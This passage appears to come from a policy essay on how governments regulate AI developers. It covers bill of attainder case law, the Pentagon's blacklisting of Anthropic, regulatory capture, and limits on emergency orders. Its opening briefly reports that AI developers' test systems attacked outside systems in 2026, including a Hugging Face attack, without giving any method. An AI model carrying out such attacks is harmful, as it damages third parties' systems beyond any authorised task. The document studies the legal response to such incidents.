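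A lawsuit over one incident also sets a standard for other developers. If the court decides that a careful developer would have cut its test systems off from the internet, every developer will have a reason to do so, including start-ups unknown to regulators. But the court sets this standard only after the harm has occurred, perhaps years later.

California could still choose defendants unfairly. Other developers' tests also led to attacks on outside systems in 2026, so OpenAI may ask why the state sued it first. That choice would be fair if it was based on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but not if it was based on political dislike. Capture is more likely when the case settles than when it is filed, because OpenAI could negotiate terms that burden its rivals, as the cigarette makers did. A judge who has to approve the settlement could ask how each term benefits the public.

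### When naming a company is unconstitutional

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The English Parliament once used such bills to condemn its enemies to death. In 1946 the US Supreme Court applied the ban to a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a congressman had accused of subversion.

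Naming someone isn't enough to break the rule, because the law must also punish them. In Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), the Supreme Court used three tests for punishment:

- **History:** does the burden resemble traditional punishments, such as prison, banishment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession?
- **Function:** could the burden reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment?
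- **Motive:** does the record show that legislators meant to punish?

The case concerned a 1974 law that put former President Richard Nixon's papers and tapes in government custody to preserve evidence and historical records. The court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one", meaning that Congress had a reason to deal with him alone. He had made an agreement under which the tapes could eventually be destroyed, while his recent predecessors' papers were already in presidential libraries.

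Courts have since applied the tests to companies. SBC v. FCC (1998) concerned a law that named 20 local telephone companies that had belonged to AT&T before its break-up. The law barred them from the long-distance business in their own regions until they opened their local networks to competitors. A Texas judge struck this down as a punishment, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that Congress had grounds to treat the companies differently because they controlled lines their rivals needed, and that the companies could end the restriction by meeting the law's conditions.

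Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, lost a similar case in 2018. Congress had banned federal agencies from using its products because it feared that the Russian government could exploit them to enter federal computers. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the constitutional ban on laws that punish a particular party without trial protects companies as well as people, but held that Congress was protecting federal computers rather than punishing Kaspersky. The company could still sell to everyone else, and Congress did not have to choose the mildest measure that would work. Courts would probably uphold the American statute on DeepSeek for the same reasons.

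TikTok v. Garland (2025) also concerned a law that named a company. The law would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court considered only whether the law violated free speech, and upheld it because China might obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users. It accepted that Congress could single out TikTok because of the app's size and China's potential control over it. The court did not decide whether the law was a bill of attainder, but the D.C. Circuit had already rejected that claim, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok.

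Later events support the worry about bargaining. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated over who would own TikTok's American business, and a group of investors that included Oracle took a large share. The statute named TikTok, so the president could settle the company's future in a single deal, and he had a say in who profited.

A law that named one giant AI developer and required it to report incidents within 72 hours would probably pass the three tests. Reporting isn't a traditional punishment, and early warning is an obvious public purpose. The case for the law would be stronger if the legislature could explain why only that developer needed the duty, and if the duty ended when the reason for it no longer applied. A total sales ban passed after the developer's chief executive had insulted a senator would be much harder to defend.

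The ban on bills of attainder restrains only legislatures, so Anthropic had to rely on other protections against Hegseth, such as free speech and the right to a hearing. The ban also covers only punishment, not laws that give one company a privilege. Some state constitutions limit such laws. New York's forbids private bills that grant a company an exclusive privilege or immunity, and California's bars a special statute where a general one could apply. These clauses make it harder for a state to give one AI developer legal protection that its rivals can't get.

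### Retaliation, favouritism or capture

The action against Anthropic was retaliation if Lin is right, or a hard-nosed purchasing decision if the D.C. Circuit is. Neither account involves capture unless a rival persuaded the department to act. OpenAI plainly benefited, since it announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but nothing in the court's account suggests that it asked for the designation. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several industry groups also filed in its support.

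The episode also complicates the theory that regulators are lenient with companies they depend on. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and was prepared to compel Anthropic to supply it, and the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. Yet this dependence led to threats, perhaps because Hegseth believed other suppliers could take over. Fannie Mae's regulator had no such alternative. The rest of the government was less hostile to Anthropic. By April officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary.

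Retaliation may still lead to capture. A developer that has watched officials blacklist a competitor has good reason to hire those officials' former colleagues, donate to their allies and avoid criticising them. If it then receives quicker approvals, the public will be harmed just as it is by ordinary capture, even though the developer first acted out of fear.

### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

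Requiring officials to give reasons worked fairly well against the first designation. The 2010 law required Hegseth to put his decision in writing and find that no milder measure was available. Lin could then compare the memo with what Anthropic's technology can do, and see that the department had never explained why milder measures would fail. A judge reviewing the White House's control of model releases would have no similar written reasons to examine.

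Criteria help only if they are narrow. As the D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law, Hegseth's decision met its written definition, but that definition is broad enough to cover almost any supplier that enforces limits on its product. Appeals are also slow. Almost nine months after the designation, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full court would hear its case. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards, which gives the next secretary little reason to offer a hearing before designating a company.

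These safeguards protect less against capture than against retaliation or favouritism. If the White House published how long each developer waited and why, a rival that had waited 30 days could ask why another had waited five. But companies would lobby over the criteria, as they did in California and Colorado, and a rule can be captured even if it has clear wording and a fair appeals process. Publication helps against capture mainly by letting rivals and campaigners see what a company asked for.

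Officials have some good reasons to keep their tests secret. A published test for hacking ability would be easier for developers to game, and might show criminals what to look for. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether officials will review their models. A judge could examine the classified tests in private.

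The case for letting officials act before they explain is strong in an emergency. If a newly released model could break into hospital computers, people might die while officials waited for a hearing, and criteria written a year earlier might not cover the danger. Courts already accept this reasoning in other fields. For example, officials can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because a warning would give the group time to move it.

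That power can be limited without making it useless. The law could require officials to give written reasons for an emergency order within two days, and the order could lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. The same limits could apply to orders under Anthropic's draft bill. An order should restrict only the dangerous model or use, and officials should have to apply it to any other developer whose model has the same ability.

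Hegseth's designation would probably not have met these conditions. It applied to the company's products in general and had no end date. The department also claimed that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic notice, yet it allowed its own staff to keep using Claude for up to six months. If it could wait that long to stop using Claude, it could have taken a week to hear Anthropic's reply. The long transition doesn't prove that the danger was invented, because replacing a system safely takes time.
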